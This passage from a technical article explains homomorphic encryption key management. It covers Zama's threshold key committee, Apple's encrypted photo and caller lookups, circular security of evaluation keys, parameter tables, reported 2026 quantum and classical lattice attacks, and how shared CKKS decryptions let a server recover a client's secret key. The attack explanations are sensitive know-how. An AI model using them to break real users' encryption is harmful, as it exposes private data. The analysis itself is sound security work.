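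To decrypt the ciphertext (42, 65), somebody has to subtract 42 × 7 from 65. Each party multiplies 42 by its own share instead.

| Party | Share of the key | 42 × share (modulo 101) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 23 |
| 2 | 47 | 55 |
| 3 | 67 | 87 |

The three products also lie on a line, which starts at 42 × 7. Without anyone computing the number 7, the first two parties can find this starting point by doubling 23 and subtracting 55. The result is −9, or 92 modulo 101. Subtracting 92 from 65 leaves 74, as in the original decryption, and the nearest message is again 3.

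The toy version is not secure, because anyone who sees party 1's product and knows the multiplier was 42 can recover the share, 27. Real protocols have to hide such intermediate values, and researchers have published attacks on threshold schemes that hide too little.

### Zama's key committee

The Zama Protocol uses this kind of custody for encrypted data on blockchains. In its submission to the US standards agency NIST, Zama divides the participants in a homomorphic application into those who encrypt, those who compute and those who decrypt. With a private chatbot, the same person encrypts and decrypts. On a blockchain, a program may have to add up encrypted amounts from hundreds of users and then reveal only the total. The server can combine the amounts only if they are all under the same key, and no single user should have that key, because they could use it to decrypt everyone else's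 data.

Zama's *KMS*, the documentation of its key management service, describes a committee of 13 nodes run by different organisations. The nodes hold shares of one global secret key for all the blockchains the protocol serves. When a program on a blockchain asks for a decryption, a component called the Gateway first checks that the program is allowed to have it. The nodes then fetch the ciphertext, decrypt it jointly and sign the result. If the result is meant for one user, they encrypt it again so that only that user can read it.

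The committee created the key in November 2025 without any member ever holding all of it. Zama reports that the ceremony took about 55 hours, all but 25 minutes of it in a preparatory phase, and that each organisation sent 10.5 terabytes of data. This is far more than the 45 GB a Bel-0 user would have to upload, but the committee runs the ceremony only once for all users. Decryption is much faster. In a test with ten parties, Cong and colleagues decrypted up to 2,048 ciphertexts in under a second.

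At least 9 of the 13 nodes must take part in what Zama calls robust decryption, which produces the right answer even if some nodes cheat. But only five members would have to pool their shares to reconstruct the key and read a user's data. Zama assumes that at most a third of the nodes are malicious, which means at most four of the 13. Shamir's method keeps the key from any four members by putting the shares on a curve that five points determine, where the toy example used a line that two points determine.

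Requiring nine matching answers makes it possible to detect false ones. Two different curves of this kind can meet in at most four places, so a wrong curve could match at most eight answers, four from honest nodes and four from the dishonest ones. A curve that matches nine must be the right one. If four nodes are dishonest or offline, the other nine are still enough to produce it.

Zama gives two reasons to think that five members will not conspire, the first of which is reputation. The operators are established companies that together secure more than $100 billion in assets elsewhere, and Zama argues that the others would detect any attempt to misbehave. That argument is convincing for a node that sends wrong answers during the protocol, but less so for a secret agreement to pool shares, which members could carry out outside the protocol without sending the other nodes anything unusual.

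The second reason is that the organisations could not easily carry out such an agreement, because each node runs inside a secure enclave provided by Amazon, and even the organisation that operates the node cannot read its own share. The enclaves also will not connect to a node that runs modified software. Zama concludes that Amazon would have to collude with the operators to break the system. But all 13 organisations depend on Amazon's enclaves, so a serious flaw in them could expose many shares at once, however honest and independent the organisations are. One attraction of homomorphic encryption was that users would not have to trust an enclave's hardware, but here they must trust it to some extent to protect the key.

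A committee can handle key loss better than a single user can. Four nodes can go offline without stopping decryption. Each node also splits its key share into encrypted fragments and gives them to independent custodians. If the share is lost, enough custodians together can restore it. Zama requires a quorum of operators for any recovery. The backup protects against accidents, but it makes the key's security depend on more people.

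A successful attack on Zama's global key would also do much more damage. Five colluding committee members who got past the enclaves could read everything encrypted under that key, whereas someone who stole one Bel-0 user's key, once users have their own, could read only that user's conversations. Zama can switch to a new key and transfer existing ciphertexts to it without decrypting them, but the attackers could still use the old key to decrypt any copies they had already made.

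Threshold custody could in principle solve Bel-0's storage problem. If all users encrypted under one key and each committee member held a share of it, the server would again need only one 45 GB set of evaluation keys, and no single company could read the prompts. Belfort has not proposed this. It would require a threshold protocol for CKKS, whereas Zama's library covers TFHE and simple versions of BGV and BFV. The committee would also have to help decrypt every answer and decide who may receive it. Otherwise the server could open its own account, submit another user's encrypted prompt as though it were the answer to its own question, and ask the committee to decrypt it.

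## Keys on users' devices at large scale: Apple's encrypted lookups

Everyone who uses Bel-0's public preview has the same secret key, but iPhones generate their own keys for encrypted lookups. Apple added two features that use these lookups to iOS 18 in 2024. Enhanced Visual Search lets people find photos by the landmarks in them, and Live Caller ID Lookup identifies a caller while the phone is ringing. In both, the device sends an encrypted query to a server with a large database, and only the device can decrypt the answer.

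A lookup needs far less computation than a chatbot, so the keys are small enough for a phone to generate and upload. This solves the custody problem, but the server can use the uploaded evaluation key to tell which requests came from the same device.

### From a photo to a landmark's name

Apple described the photo search in a research article in October 2024. It works as follows:

1. A model on the device checks whether a region of the photo may contain a landmark.
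2. The device turns that region into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. It rounds each number to 8 bits to keep the request small.
3. Apple divides its landmark index into shards, which are groups of similar entries. The device has a list of the shards' central points and picks the one closest to the embedding.
4. The device encrypts the embedding and sends it with the shard's number, which the server can read.
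5. The server computes encrypted scores for how closely the embedding matches the landmarks in that shard. It packs the scores into one ciphertext and returns them with the landmarks' names.
6. The device decrypts the scores. A second model on the device picks the best match, taking into account location data and the landmark's popularity, and the device saves the name with the photo.

Encrypting the embedding matters because it can reveal much of the data it was made from. *Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the search method, cites research that recovered up to 92% of the original data from embeddings.

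To see how the server computes the scores in step 5, suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The device encrypts (3, 1), and the shard contains two landmarks, (5, 1) and (2, 4). To score a landmark, the server multiplies matching positions and adds the results, which gives 5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 16 for the first and 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10 for the second. It can compute both scores together. It multiplies the encrypted (3, 1) by (5, 4) to get (15, 4). Then it swaps the positions inside the ciphertext, which requires the evaluation key, and multiplies the resulting (1, 3) by (1, 2) to get (1, 6). It adds the two results to get an encrypted (16, 10), which only the device can read.

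Apple uses BFV, an exact scheme, with a stated security level of 128 bits against both ordinary and quantum computers. In *Wally*, the polynomials have 4,096 coefficients and the modulus has 83 bits. The published limit on the modulus for 128-bit security, scaled down to polynomials of this size, is roughly 108 bits, so these parameters leave some margin.

Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, a support page, says that the decryption keys stay on the device and that Apple does not store requests after returning the results. The encryption enforces only the first promise. If Apple kept the requests, it could not read the embeddings, but it would have a record of the shard numbers and evaluation keys.

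### How an evaluation key can identify a device

In most homomorphic systems, the server stores a client's evaluation key and reuses it for all of that client's later requests. The server must match each request to its key, which lets it link requests from the same client.

With the photo search, this would reveal more than the number of requests. The server could learn little about a person from one shard number, but a long series from one device could suggest where its owner has travelled, even though the server can't read the embeddings.

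The design in *Wally* avoids this by generating a new secret key and a new evaluation key for every query, so the keys don't link one query to the next. A stolen secret key would also decrypt only one query and its answer.

Fresh keys make each request larger. Asi and colleagues report that evaluation keys account for most of the request, even after they reduced the keys to two parts, one for each of two shift sizes. In their test on 3.2 million entries, a search that checked one shard used 0.56 MB of traffic in total. Bel-0 could not use fresh keys for each question, because each question would then require a 45 GB upload.

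Apple's research article refers readers to *Wally* for details of the photo search, but does not state how often the deployed version changes its keys.

### Live Caller ID Lookup

For caller identification, Apple supplies the software on the phone, and the maker of a caller ID app, such as Truecaller, runs the server. This division gives users some protection that Bel-0's web page lacks. The company that receives the encrypted phone numbers does not write the software that holds the secret key, so it cannot change that software to obtain the key.

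The lookup uses private information retrieval, a way to fetch a database entry without revealing which one. In its simplest form, the device encrypts a 1 for the entry it wants and a 0 for every other entry. The server multiplies each entry by the matching ciphertext and adds up the results. Every entry except the requested one is multiplied by zero, so only the requested entry remains in the encrypted sum, and the server can't tell which one it is. The server has to process every entry, because skipping one would show that the device had not asked for it. In practice, the device packs the ones and zeros into a single ciphertext, and the server uses the evaluation key to unpack them.

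Apple's open-source library for these operations also uses BFV. Boemer, Tarbe and Rishi say in *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* that Live Caller ID Lookup requires parameters with 128-bit post-quantum security.

Unlike the design in *Wally*, caller identification reuses its evaluation keys, probably in part for speed. A photo search can run in the background, but a caller's name has to appear before the phone stops ringing, and a key already on the server does not delay the request.

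*Live Caller ID*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, describes how one company's server handles evaluation keys. The phone checks whether the server already has a valid key and uploads one if it doesn't. Requests carry a value called User-Identifier, and the server stores each key under that value together with a code for the encryption settings.

The developer who started the thread asked whether it was a bug that the identifier for a single phone changed after a few days. Kevin Elliott, an Apple engineer, replied that the change was intentional, because a stable identifier would help the server connect users to their activity. Phones stop using an evaluation key after about seven days. Each user normally has two keys, one for blocking calls and one for identifying callers, and may briefly have four while new keys replace old ones. Elliott advised developers to delete keys 10 to 14 days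 after receiving them.

The developer's server had instead collected 11,000 keys from about 100 testers in 12 to 15 hours. Apple's engineers suspected that the server was failing to notify phones that it already had their keys, so the phones kept uploading new ones.

The server can link requests from the same phone for about a week. It can't read the phone numbers, but it can see roughly how often and when that phone receives calls. If the operator has split the database into shards, the server also learns a few bits of a scrambled version of each number, which the phone uses to choose the shard. If the same person called every evening, each call would trigger a request to the same shard. Changing the keys weekly stops the server from using them to extend this record over months or years.

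Apple has since opened the same system to other uses. Apple's *Verify identity and establish trust*, a 2026 page for developers, lists Live Caller ID Lookup next to a filter that checks web addresses against an app maker's server. Browsing can produce far more lookups than phone calls do. If the filter keeps its evaluation keys for as long as Live Caller ID Lookup does, the server could build a much more detailed record of when someone is online.

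### Relays, tokens and fake queries

Changing keys would achieve little if every request arrived from the same network address, so both features send requests through relays. For photos, a third party runs a relay that hides the device's address from Apple. For caller identification, according to Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy*, requests pass through two relays run by different parties. The first relay removes the phone's address and can't see where the request is going. A third-party provider runs the second.

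The user has to trust the relay operators not to share what they know with the server. In the photo search, Apple and the relay operator could together work out which device had searched which shard. They still could not read the embedding, because neither has the secret key.

A caller ID company may also want to restrict its service to registered users without learning who is asking. For this, Apple uses Privacy Pass, a protocol for anonymous tokens. The app proves to the server that its user is registered and receives a long-term token, which it gives to the phone's operating system. The operating system then gets several private tokens from the server and uses them to authenticate its queries. The server can check that a query comes from a registered user but can't identify the user. The app never sees the private tokens or the phone numbers.

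These tokens do not fully prevent the server from linking queries. If it answers two queries with the same stored evaluation key, it can link them to one phone even if their tokens differ, though it can't use the tokens to connect them to a named account.

The server can read the shard numbers in photo search queries, so devices also send fake queries to hide the real ones. In *Wally*, a fake query contains an encrypted dummy value and a randomly chosen shard, and devices send an average of one or two for each real query. Each device sends its queries separately, at random times within a fixed period, so that the server can't identify it by a burst of requests. The server sees only how many queries each shard receives and can't tell how many are real.

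Asi and colleagues measure the protection with differential privacy, which limits how much one person's queries can change what the server sees. With a privacy parameter ε, anything the server observes can be at most e^ε times as likely with one set of queries from that person as with another, apart from a small allowance δ. Apple gives an ε of 0.8 and a δ of one in a million for each user's photo library. Since e^0.8 is about 2.2, someone who started with even odds between two possible sets of queries could become at most about 69% sure of one of them, ignoring δ.

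*Wally* uses a stricter ε of 0.1, which would keep that figure below 53%, but only for a single period. Under the simplest accounting, the values from each period add up, so someone who took part in eight periods would reach 0.8. Apple's article does not explain how the total stays at 0.8 for a person who adds photos for years.

The guarantee also depends on other people's devices. Fake queries from all devices together protect each user, so users get less protection if some devices don't send theirs. To tolerate 10% of devices doing this, the rest would have to send 11% more fake queries. According to Elliott, Live Caller ID Lookup sends no fake requests, so it lacks this protection.

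| Measure | Feature | What it hides from the server | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays | Both | The device's network address | Relay operators do not share records with the server |
| Fake queries at random times | Photo search | Which shards the user searched | Enough other devices send fake queries too |
| Anonymous tokens | Caller identification | Which registered user is asking | Apple's software and the token protocol |
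| New keys | Photo search, for every query in *Wally*; caller identification, about weekly | Which queries came from the same device | Apple's software replaces the keys |

Users of the photo search have to trust Apple both as the operator of the server and as the author of the software that has access to the photos, generates the keys and sends the fake queries. The relay is the only part in the table that another company controls.

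### The dispute over consent

The photo search appears to have arrived with iOS 18.1 on 28 October 2024, according to a Register report quoted in beSpacific's *Apple auto-opts everyone into having their photos analyzed by AI for landmarks*. Apple turned it on by default. Few people noticed until the end of December, when the software developer Jeff Johnson found the setting and wrote about it. Michael Tsai's *Privacy of Photos.app’s Enhanced Visual Search* (2025) collects the reactions.

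Johnson argued that privacy involves ownership as well as secrecy, so Apple needed permission to upload data derived from people's photos, however well it protected that data. Johnson did not want the feature and saw no reason to accept even a small risk for it. The cryptographer Matthew Green objected to the lack of warning. Green would have liked to study the design for leaks first, but found the setting already on after taking about 400 photos of recognisable places on holiday. The writer Nick Heer thought Apple had built the feature responsibly in nearly every way, but found it hard to trust because Apple had explained it poorly and turned it on without asking.

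In the legal notice that Johnson quotes, Apple says that the encryption, fake queries and relay prevent it from learning what is in the photos, and that users can turn the feature off at any time. One commenter on Tsai's page agreed that Apple should have asked first, but noted that people already complain about too many permission requests and that many would never discover a feature that was off by default.

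None of these critics reported a flaw in the encryption. Johnson's objection about permission would stand even if every protection worked perfectly. Green's objection was partly technical. Independent experts can find weaknesses that a company has missed, and he objected that they had not had enough time to look.

Another commenter worried that a government could order Apple to add other images to the landmark index and have the phone report a match. Homomorphic encryption doesn't protect against this, because Apple chooses what is in the index and writes the software that reads the decrypted result. It could comply without decrypting anything on its servers.

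Apple continues to promote the research behind the photo search, which was among the publications discussed at its 2026 workshop on privacy-preserving machine learning. People can turn the feature off in the Photos settings, though one user on Tsai's page had to do so separately on each device.

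## What the evaluation key contains and what its safety rests on

Apple's phones change their evaluation keys so that a server cannot use them to link requests for long. The harm would be far greater if the server could work out the secret key from an evaluation key. This is a reasonable worry because the common kinds of evaluation key all contain the secret key, or something computed from it, in encrypted form.

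### Relinearisation, rotation and bootstrapping keys

| Key | What it contains in encrypted form | What the server uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Relinearisation key | The square of the secret key | Shortening a ciphertext after a multiplication |
| Rotation key | The secret key with its coefficients rearranged | Moving numbers to other positions in a ciphertext |
| Bootstrapping key | The secret key itself | Refreshing a ciphertext so that it can undergo more operations |

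Multiplying two ciphertexts produces one with three parts, and decrypting it requires both s and s². In the toy scheme the secret key s is 7, so s² is 49. The relinearisation key is an encryption of 49 under the key 7, without the usual multiplication by 25. One example is (20, 89), because 20 × 7 + 49 + 1 = 190, which is 89 modulo 101. If the third part of the product is 57, it contributes 57 × s² to the decryption. The server can multiply (20, 89) by 57 and add the result to the other two parts, which gives an ordinary two-part ciphertext.

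The multiplication also turns the error of 1 into 57, but the toy scheme only tolerates errors below 12.5. The client therefore supplies encryptions of s², 2s², 4s², and so on, up to 64s². Since 57 = 32 + 16 + 8 + 1, the server adds four of these ciphertexts and picks up only four small errors. The key now consists of seven ciphertexts instead of one, which is part of the reason evaluation keys are so large.

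*SoK* (Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan, 2024), a survey of the theory behind these keys, treats such steps as cases of key switching. A switching key is an encryption of one secret key under another. The server can use it to convert a ciphertext under the first key into one under the second without learning the message.

Rotation keys are switching keys too. A real secret key is a polynomial, stored as a list of coefficients. To move the numbers inside a ciphertext, the server rearranges the coefficients of both parts and flips some of the signs. The ciphertext then decrypts only under a secret key changed in the same way. For example, with four coefficients, one rearrangement turns the secret (1, 1, 0, −1) into (1, −1, 0, 1). The rotation key is an encryption of the second list under the first, and the server uses it to convert the ciphertext so that the client's original key can decrypt it.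 Each size of shift needs its own rotation key, although a server can combine several shifts to make others.

With a bootstrapping key, the server can run the decryption formula without seeing the secret s. To refresh the ciphertext (42, 65), it computes 65 − 42 × s and rounds to the nearest message, both under encryption. The result is a new ciphertext for the message 3. The rounding discards the old error, so the new ciphertext contains only the error from the bootstrapping itself. In CKKS, which has no exact message to round to, bootstrapping instead restores room for further multiplications.

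The server cannot decrypt anything with these keys. Each is a ciphertext under the client's key, and so is whatever the server computes with it, including the output of bootstrapping. This protection depends on the client generating the keys correctly. If faulty software encrypted the client's secret under a key that the server knew, the server could switch every ciphertext to that key and read it.

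The client must also never decrypt its own evaluation key for someone else. An attacker who may request decryptions could submit the evaluation key and receive the decrypted secret key. Bossuat and colleagues give this as a reason why current schemes can't easily meet the stronger security notions. Rotation keys can also help a dishonest server that watches how the client reacts to its answers.

### Encrypting a key under itself

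The usual security proof does not cover an evaluation key. In the IND-CPA game, the attacker chooses two messages without knowing the secret key. It therefore cannot choose the key as one of them, so the game leaves out ciphertexts that contain the key. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who introduced this kind of definition, already pointed out the danger of such ciphertexts.

A scheme has circular security if it remains secure when the attacker also has an encryption of the secret key under itself. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan use the term broadly, to include encryptions of functions of the key such as its square. The issue also comes up outside homomorphic encryption, for example when a program encrypts a whole disk that contains its own key.

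A scheme can be IND-CPA secure without being circular secure. Suppose we modify an IND-CPA secure scheme so that its encryption program outputs the secret key unencrypted whenever the message is that key. The modified scheme is still IND-CPA secure, because an attacker in the IND-CPA game has almost no chance of guessing the key and triggering this behaviour. But publishing an encryption of the secret key would reveal the key.

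This example relies on the program recognising the whole key, which a program that encrypts one bit at a time could not do. Researchers have since built more elaborate schemes that encrypt single bits and still fail, and others that fail only when two or more keys encrypt one another in a loop. TFHE contains such a loop, because its bootstrapping key encrypts one secret under a second, and a switching key encrypts the second under the first.

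These schemes are artificial, and their failure is not evidence that CKKS or TFHE has the same weakness. But they rule out a general proof that every IND-CPA secure scheme is circular secure, so any argument that an evaluation key is safe has to use the mathematics of the particular scheme.

### What cryptographers can prove

Part of the argument is simple for learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind the toy scheme. The pair (5, 36) is an encryption of 0 with error 1. Subtracting 1 from its first number gives (4, 36), which decrypts to 36 − 28 = 8, the secret key 7 plus the error of 1. Anyone can therefore turn an encryption of 0 into an encryption of the secret key without knowing the key, so publishing such a ciphertext gives an attacker nothing new.

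Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan prove that a harder version, in which the client encrypts each bit of the key separately, is safe if LWE is hard. Their proof requires a much longer key than the ordinary LWE problem it starts from, at least 128 times as long with a 64-bit modulus. Nobody would choose parameters this way, so the result is mainly evidence that this circular use of the key is harmless in principle.

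The trick with (5, 36) does not work for the relinearisation key, because changing the first number of a ciphertext adds a multiple of s to the decrypted value, never a multiple of s². For this case Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan have only a conjecture, circLWE, that if LWE is hard, it stays hard when the attacker also has encryptions of the products of all pairs of key bits.

They prove several things about the conjecture, which at least make it easier to study:

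- It is enough to establish the security of several representative homomorphic schemes, which had each relied on a slightly different assumption.
- If it holds for one key, it also holds for a group of keys that all encrypt one another.
- An attacker who could merely tell ciphertexts from random numbers, given this key material, could recover the whole secret key in a version of the problem with less noise. An attack could therefore not stop at a small, harmless leak.

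Researchers have been looking for a proof of circular security since Gentry's 2009 scheme, and Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan call the lack of one embarrassing. The only known way to allow unlimited computation without assuming circular security uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use.

For computations of limited depth, the client can avoid the assumption by generating a chain of secret keys and encrypting each one under the next, so that no key ever encrypts itself. The ordinary proof then works backward from the last key. Nothing encrypts that key, so the ciphertexts under it are safe and could just as well contain zeros. That makes the second-last key safe, and the same argument applies to each earlier key. This proof doesn't work for a loop, which has no last key to start from. But a chain needs new key material for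 every level of multiplication, whereas a system that bootstraps can reuse the same material indefinitely.

Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan's results also do not apply directly to Ring-LWE, which most practical schemes use for speed, and they leave rotation keys as an open problem. An encrypted chatbot that uses rotations and bootstrapping under CKKS therefore relies on an assumption that even the conjecture does not cover.

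No published attack appears to exploit the circle in the main homomorphic schemes. The lack of attacks is evidence of security, but it is weaker than the corresponding evidence for LWE itself. Researchers have published sample instances of lattice problems as challenges for others to break, but had published none for circular security when the survey appeared. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan also recall that designers of obfuscation schemes once proposed circular versions of LWE, which they claimed resembled the homomorphic kind, and that others soon broke them.

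### Choosing the parameters

Even if circular security holds, an attacker can try to solve the underlying lattice problem. Its difficulty depends mainly on the modulus, the number of coefficients in the secret polynomial (called the ring dimension or degree) and how the client picks those coefficients.

A longer computation needs a larger modulus, because the growing noise has to stay small in comparison. With the same initial noise, however, a larger modulus makes the secret easier to find. The designer makes up for this with a higher ring dimension, which slows down every operation. The community group HomomorphicEncryption.org, on its page *Security Guidelines*, refers developers to the tables by Bossuat and colleagues as more up to date than its earlier ones. For secrets whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, they give these limits on the modulus:

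| Ring dimension | 128-bit security | 192-bit security | 256-bit security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 106 bits | 73 bits | 56 bits |
| 16,384 | 430 bits | 297 bits | 230 bits |
| 65,536 | 1,747 bits | 1,199 bits | 929 bits |
| 131,072 | 3,523 bits | 2,411 bits | 1,866 bits |

The limit applies to the largest modulus in the system, which is often the evaluation key's. In an example for the OpenFHE library, BFV ciphertexts with 16,384 coefficients have a 360-bit modulus, enough for ten multiplications in a row. The evaluation key uses 60 more bits to keep errors small during key switching, bringing the total to 420, just under the limit of 430. Splitting the numbers into more digits during key switching can leave more of those bits for the computation, but it makes the evaluation key larger and slower to use.

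In TFHE, by contrast, the modulus is usually fixed at 32 or 64 bits, and the designer adjusts the noise. With a 64-bit modulus and a secret of 1,024 bits, for example, the noise needs a standard deviation of at least about 2⁴⁰ for 128-bit security.

The limits come from the Lattice Estimator, an open-source tool that estimates how many operations many known attacks would take. The fastest attack determines the security level. Zama's *security and cryptography*, a documentation page for its TFHE library, gives an example in which the fastest attack takes about 2^134.8 operations, so Zama rates the parameters at about 134 bits. The tool does not include every known attack, and a faster one would lower the figures. It also covers only attacks on LWE, so a high estimate is not evidence of circular security.

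### Sparse secrets

The tables don't cover sparse secrets, in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. Many systems use such secrets because they reduce the computation needed for bootstrapping. In CKKS, for instance, the server has to remove an unwanted multiple of the modulus during bootstrapping. With fewer nonzero coefficients, this multiple stays within a smaller range, so the server can remove it with a simpler polynomial.

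Sparse secrets also help an attacker, who can guess that certain coefficients are zero and solve the smaller problem that remains. If one coefficient in 100 is nonzero, a guess that 20 particular coefficients are all zero is right about 82% of the time. If each coefficient is instead equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the same guess is right about once in 3.5 billion tries.

Bossuat and colleagues left sparse secrets out of their tables because the Lattice Estimator could not yet estimate how much computation several attacks on them require. HomomorphicEncryption.org lists a repository for sparse secrets as a current project. A developer who picks a modulus from the tables and then uses a sparse secret gets less security than the tables indicate, and until the repository is ready, there is no standard figure for how much less. Some CKKS systems reduce this risk by using a sparse secret only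 during bootstrapping, and others bootstrap without one.

Researchers have also trained transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to recover sparse secrets. These attacks have worked on secrets with up to 1,024 coefficients when the modulus is relatively large. Bossuat and colleagues did not consider them further because it was unclear whether they could work at the sizes that homomorphic encryption uses.

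### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

The tables also depend on two judgements about future attacks. Bossuat and colleagues treated Ring-LWE as being as hard as plain LWE, because nobody knew how to exploit its extra algebraic structure. They also dropped an earlier set of tables for attackers with quantum computers, after research suggested that these computers would speed up the best attacks only modestly.

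On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released results, found with AI, that bear on both judgements. The main one is a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group. According to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the results, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time and solves some versions of Ring-LWE and of Module-LWE, a related problem that combines several polynomials.

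"Quasi-polynomial" describes how the running time grows with the ring degree n. If an exponential-time attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n doubles the exponent. A simple quasi-polynomial running time is n raised to the power log₂ n, or 2 raised to the power (log₂ n)². When n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, this exponent rises only from 100 to 121. These figures illustrate the growth but don't estimate the actual algorithm's running time, which also depends on constants and on the number of polynomials, or rank.

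CIRG found that, against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to resist quantum computers, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions. CIRG expects improvements soon, but does not know whether they will let the attack break any practical system with less computation than existing attacks.

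Anthropic also reported no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the kind plain LWE is based on. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured systems.

Just before the paper came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a more pessimistic view, writing in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He agreed that the attack was impractical. His view is compatible with CIRG's assessment because hardness in complexity theory concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Aaronson was more cautious after reading the paper. In an update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he noted that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank,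 and that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve this.

### What it means for homomorphic encryption

The standards get little of their protection from raising the ring degree. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep it at 256 and add more polynomials for greater security. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) notes that standardised schemes use degrees of at most 1,024, much smaller than the extremely large degrees at which the new algorithm has an advantage.

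BFV, BGV and CKKS instead use a single polynomial and raise its degree, which reaches 65,536 in Themis, the encrypted Llama 3. The algorithm's advantage grows with the degree, so the reassurance for ML-KEM does not automatically extend to these schemes. TFHE is closer to the standards in this respect, since Zama's example parameters combine four polynomials of degree 512.

This comparison does not show how hard it would be to attack a homomorphic scheme. Ryan points out that whether such an attack succeeds also depends heavily on the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank. ML-KEM has a 12-bit modulus, while CKKS systems often have one of more than a thousand bits. CIRG did not assess any homomorphic parameters, and as of 5 December 2026 nobody else appears to have published such an assessment, so there is no sound basis for estimating the difficulty.

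*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that the attack would need resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems, and that designers should choose parameters that leave room for advances in AI-assisted attacks. Goldwasser has expertise in the question and also a commercial interest in it, as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption. The article does not analyse homomorphic parameters separately.

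CIRG generally advises choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that schemes are easy to replace. Encrypted machine learning can follow only some of this advice without losing much efficiency. At 65,536 coefficients, moving from 128-bit to 192-bit security reduces the permitted modulus from 1,747 bits to 1,199, which leaves less room for computation between bootstraps. Raising the ring degree to increase security against known attacks may also do little against this one.

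Two computers exchanging a key can easily combine schemes by mixing secrets from two methods, so that an attacker must break both. A server that computes on ciphertexts has no comparably simple option, because it cannot multiply a number encrypted under one scheme by a number encrypted under another.

Aaronson expects the field to fall back on unstructured LWE and accept larger keys. Homomorphic encryption would then need far more space. A ring ciphertext with 32,768 coefficients in each of its two parts can hold up to 32,768 numbers. In the simplest unstructured scheme with a secret of the same length, each number needs its own ciphertext of 32,769 values, so the same data takes up about 16,000 times as much space. More efficient packing methods exist, but they enlarge the keys.

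Future attacks matter most to users whose data must stay secret for a long time. The server receives the ciphertexts and evaluation keys in normal operation, and it could keep them until a better algorithm and a large quantum computer exist. The parameters used to encrypt a medical record, for example, have to remain safe for as long as the record needs to stay private.

The results are easy to confuse with another announcement from the same week. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods but said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

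### A separate attack by ordinary computers

In a footnote, CIRG distinguishes Anthropic's algorithm from recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. Those attacks follow from OpenAI's October 2026 disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that, for some basic logic problems, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions takes exponential time in the worst case.

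CIRG names no paper, but *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes an attack that fits. ChatGPT wrote the text, with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The attack expresses a Ring-LWE problem as a large network of true-or-false conditions and applies OpenAI's method to it. The basic version assumes that the secret's coefficients are all 0 or 1 and that the errors lie within a known range. This lets the attack reduce the modulus to a small number without changing the answer, which keeps the network fairly compact. Later parts of the paper extend the method to other secrets and rings under further conditions.

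The improvement is slight even in theory. An exponential attack has an exponent proportional to n, and this attack divides that exponent by roughly the square root of log n, which rises only from about 3.2 at n = 1,024 to 4.5 at n = 1,048,576. Smart says the attack is not practical, because OpenAI's method starts to help only at astronomical sizes.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster of the method's two versions does more than try every possibility only when a problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such a problem, so for any key that a client could generate, the method amounts to exhaustive search.

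## When clients share decrypted results: the attacks of 2021 and 2024

A client can accidentally reveal its secret key by sharing an answer it decrypted under CKKS, even though the lattice attacks of late 2026 would take far too long to find a real key. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that anyone who sees both the answer and its ciphertext can work out the key, often in seconds on an ordinary computer. In 2024 two other groups found a related weakness in the exact schemes.

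### How a decrypted number reveals the key

CKKS decryption returns the answer with the noise still in it. A server that sees this result can subtract it from the ciphertext, which cancels the noise and leaves an equation that the server can solve for the key with ordinary algebra.

In the toy scheme, a CKKS client would decrypt (42, 65) to 74 and divide by 25 to get 2.96. If the client shares 2.96 with the server, the server can multiply it by 25 to recover 74. Since 65 − 42 × s is then 74 modulo 101, 42 × s must be 92 modulo 101, and the only key that fits is 7. A client using an exact scheme would have rounded the answer to 3 before sharing it. The server could then work out only that the error was between −12 and 12, which leaves many possible keys.

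Real keys are much longer, but a single shared result usually gives the server as many equations as the key has coefficients. The server doesn't need to know the client's input or depart from the protocol, so even an honest-but-curious server can carry out the attack.

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib, the main open-source libraries for CKKS at the time. They used each library to run computations common in machine learning, such as the variance of a large set of numbers and the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The ring dimension was 65,536 and the modulus about 350 bits, which made the underlying lattice problem harder than searching for a 256-bit key.

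For the variance, they tried each of 30 combinations of settings 100 times on each library. With 26 of the combinations, they recovered the complete secret key every time from all four libraries. Each run took between several seconds and a minute, mostly to generate keys and run the encrypted computation.

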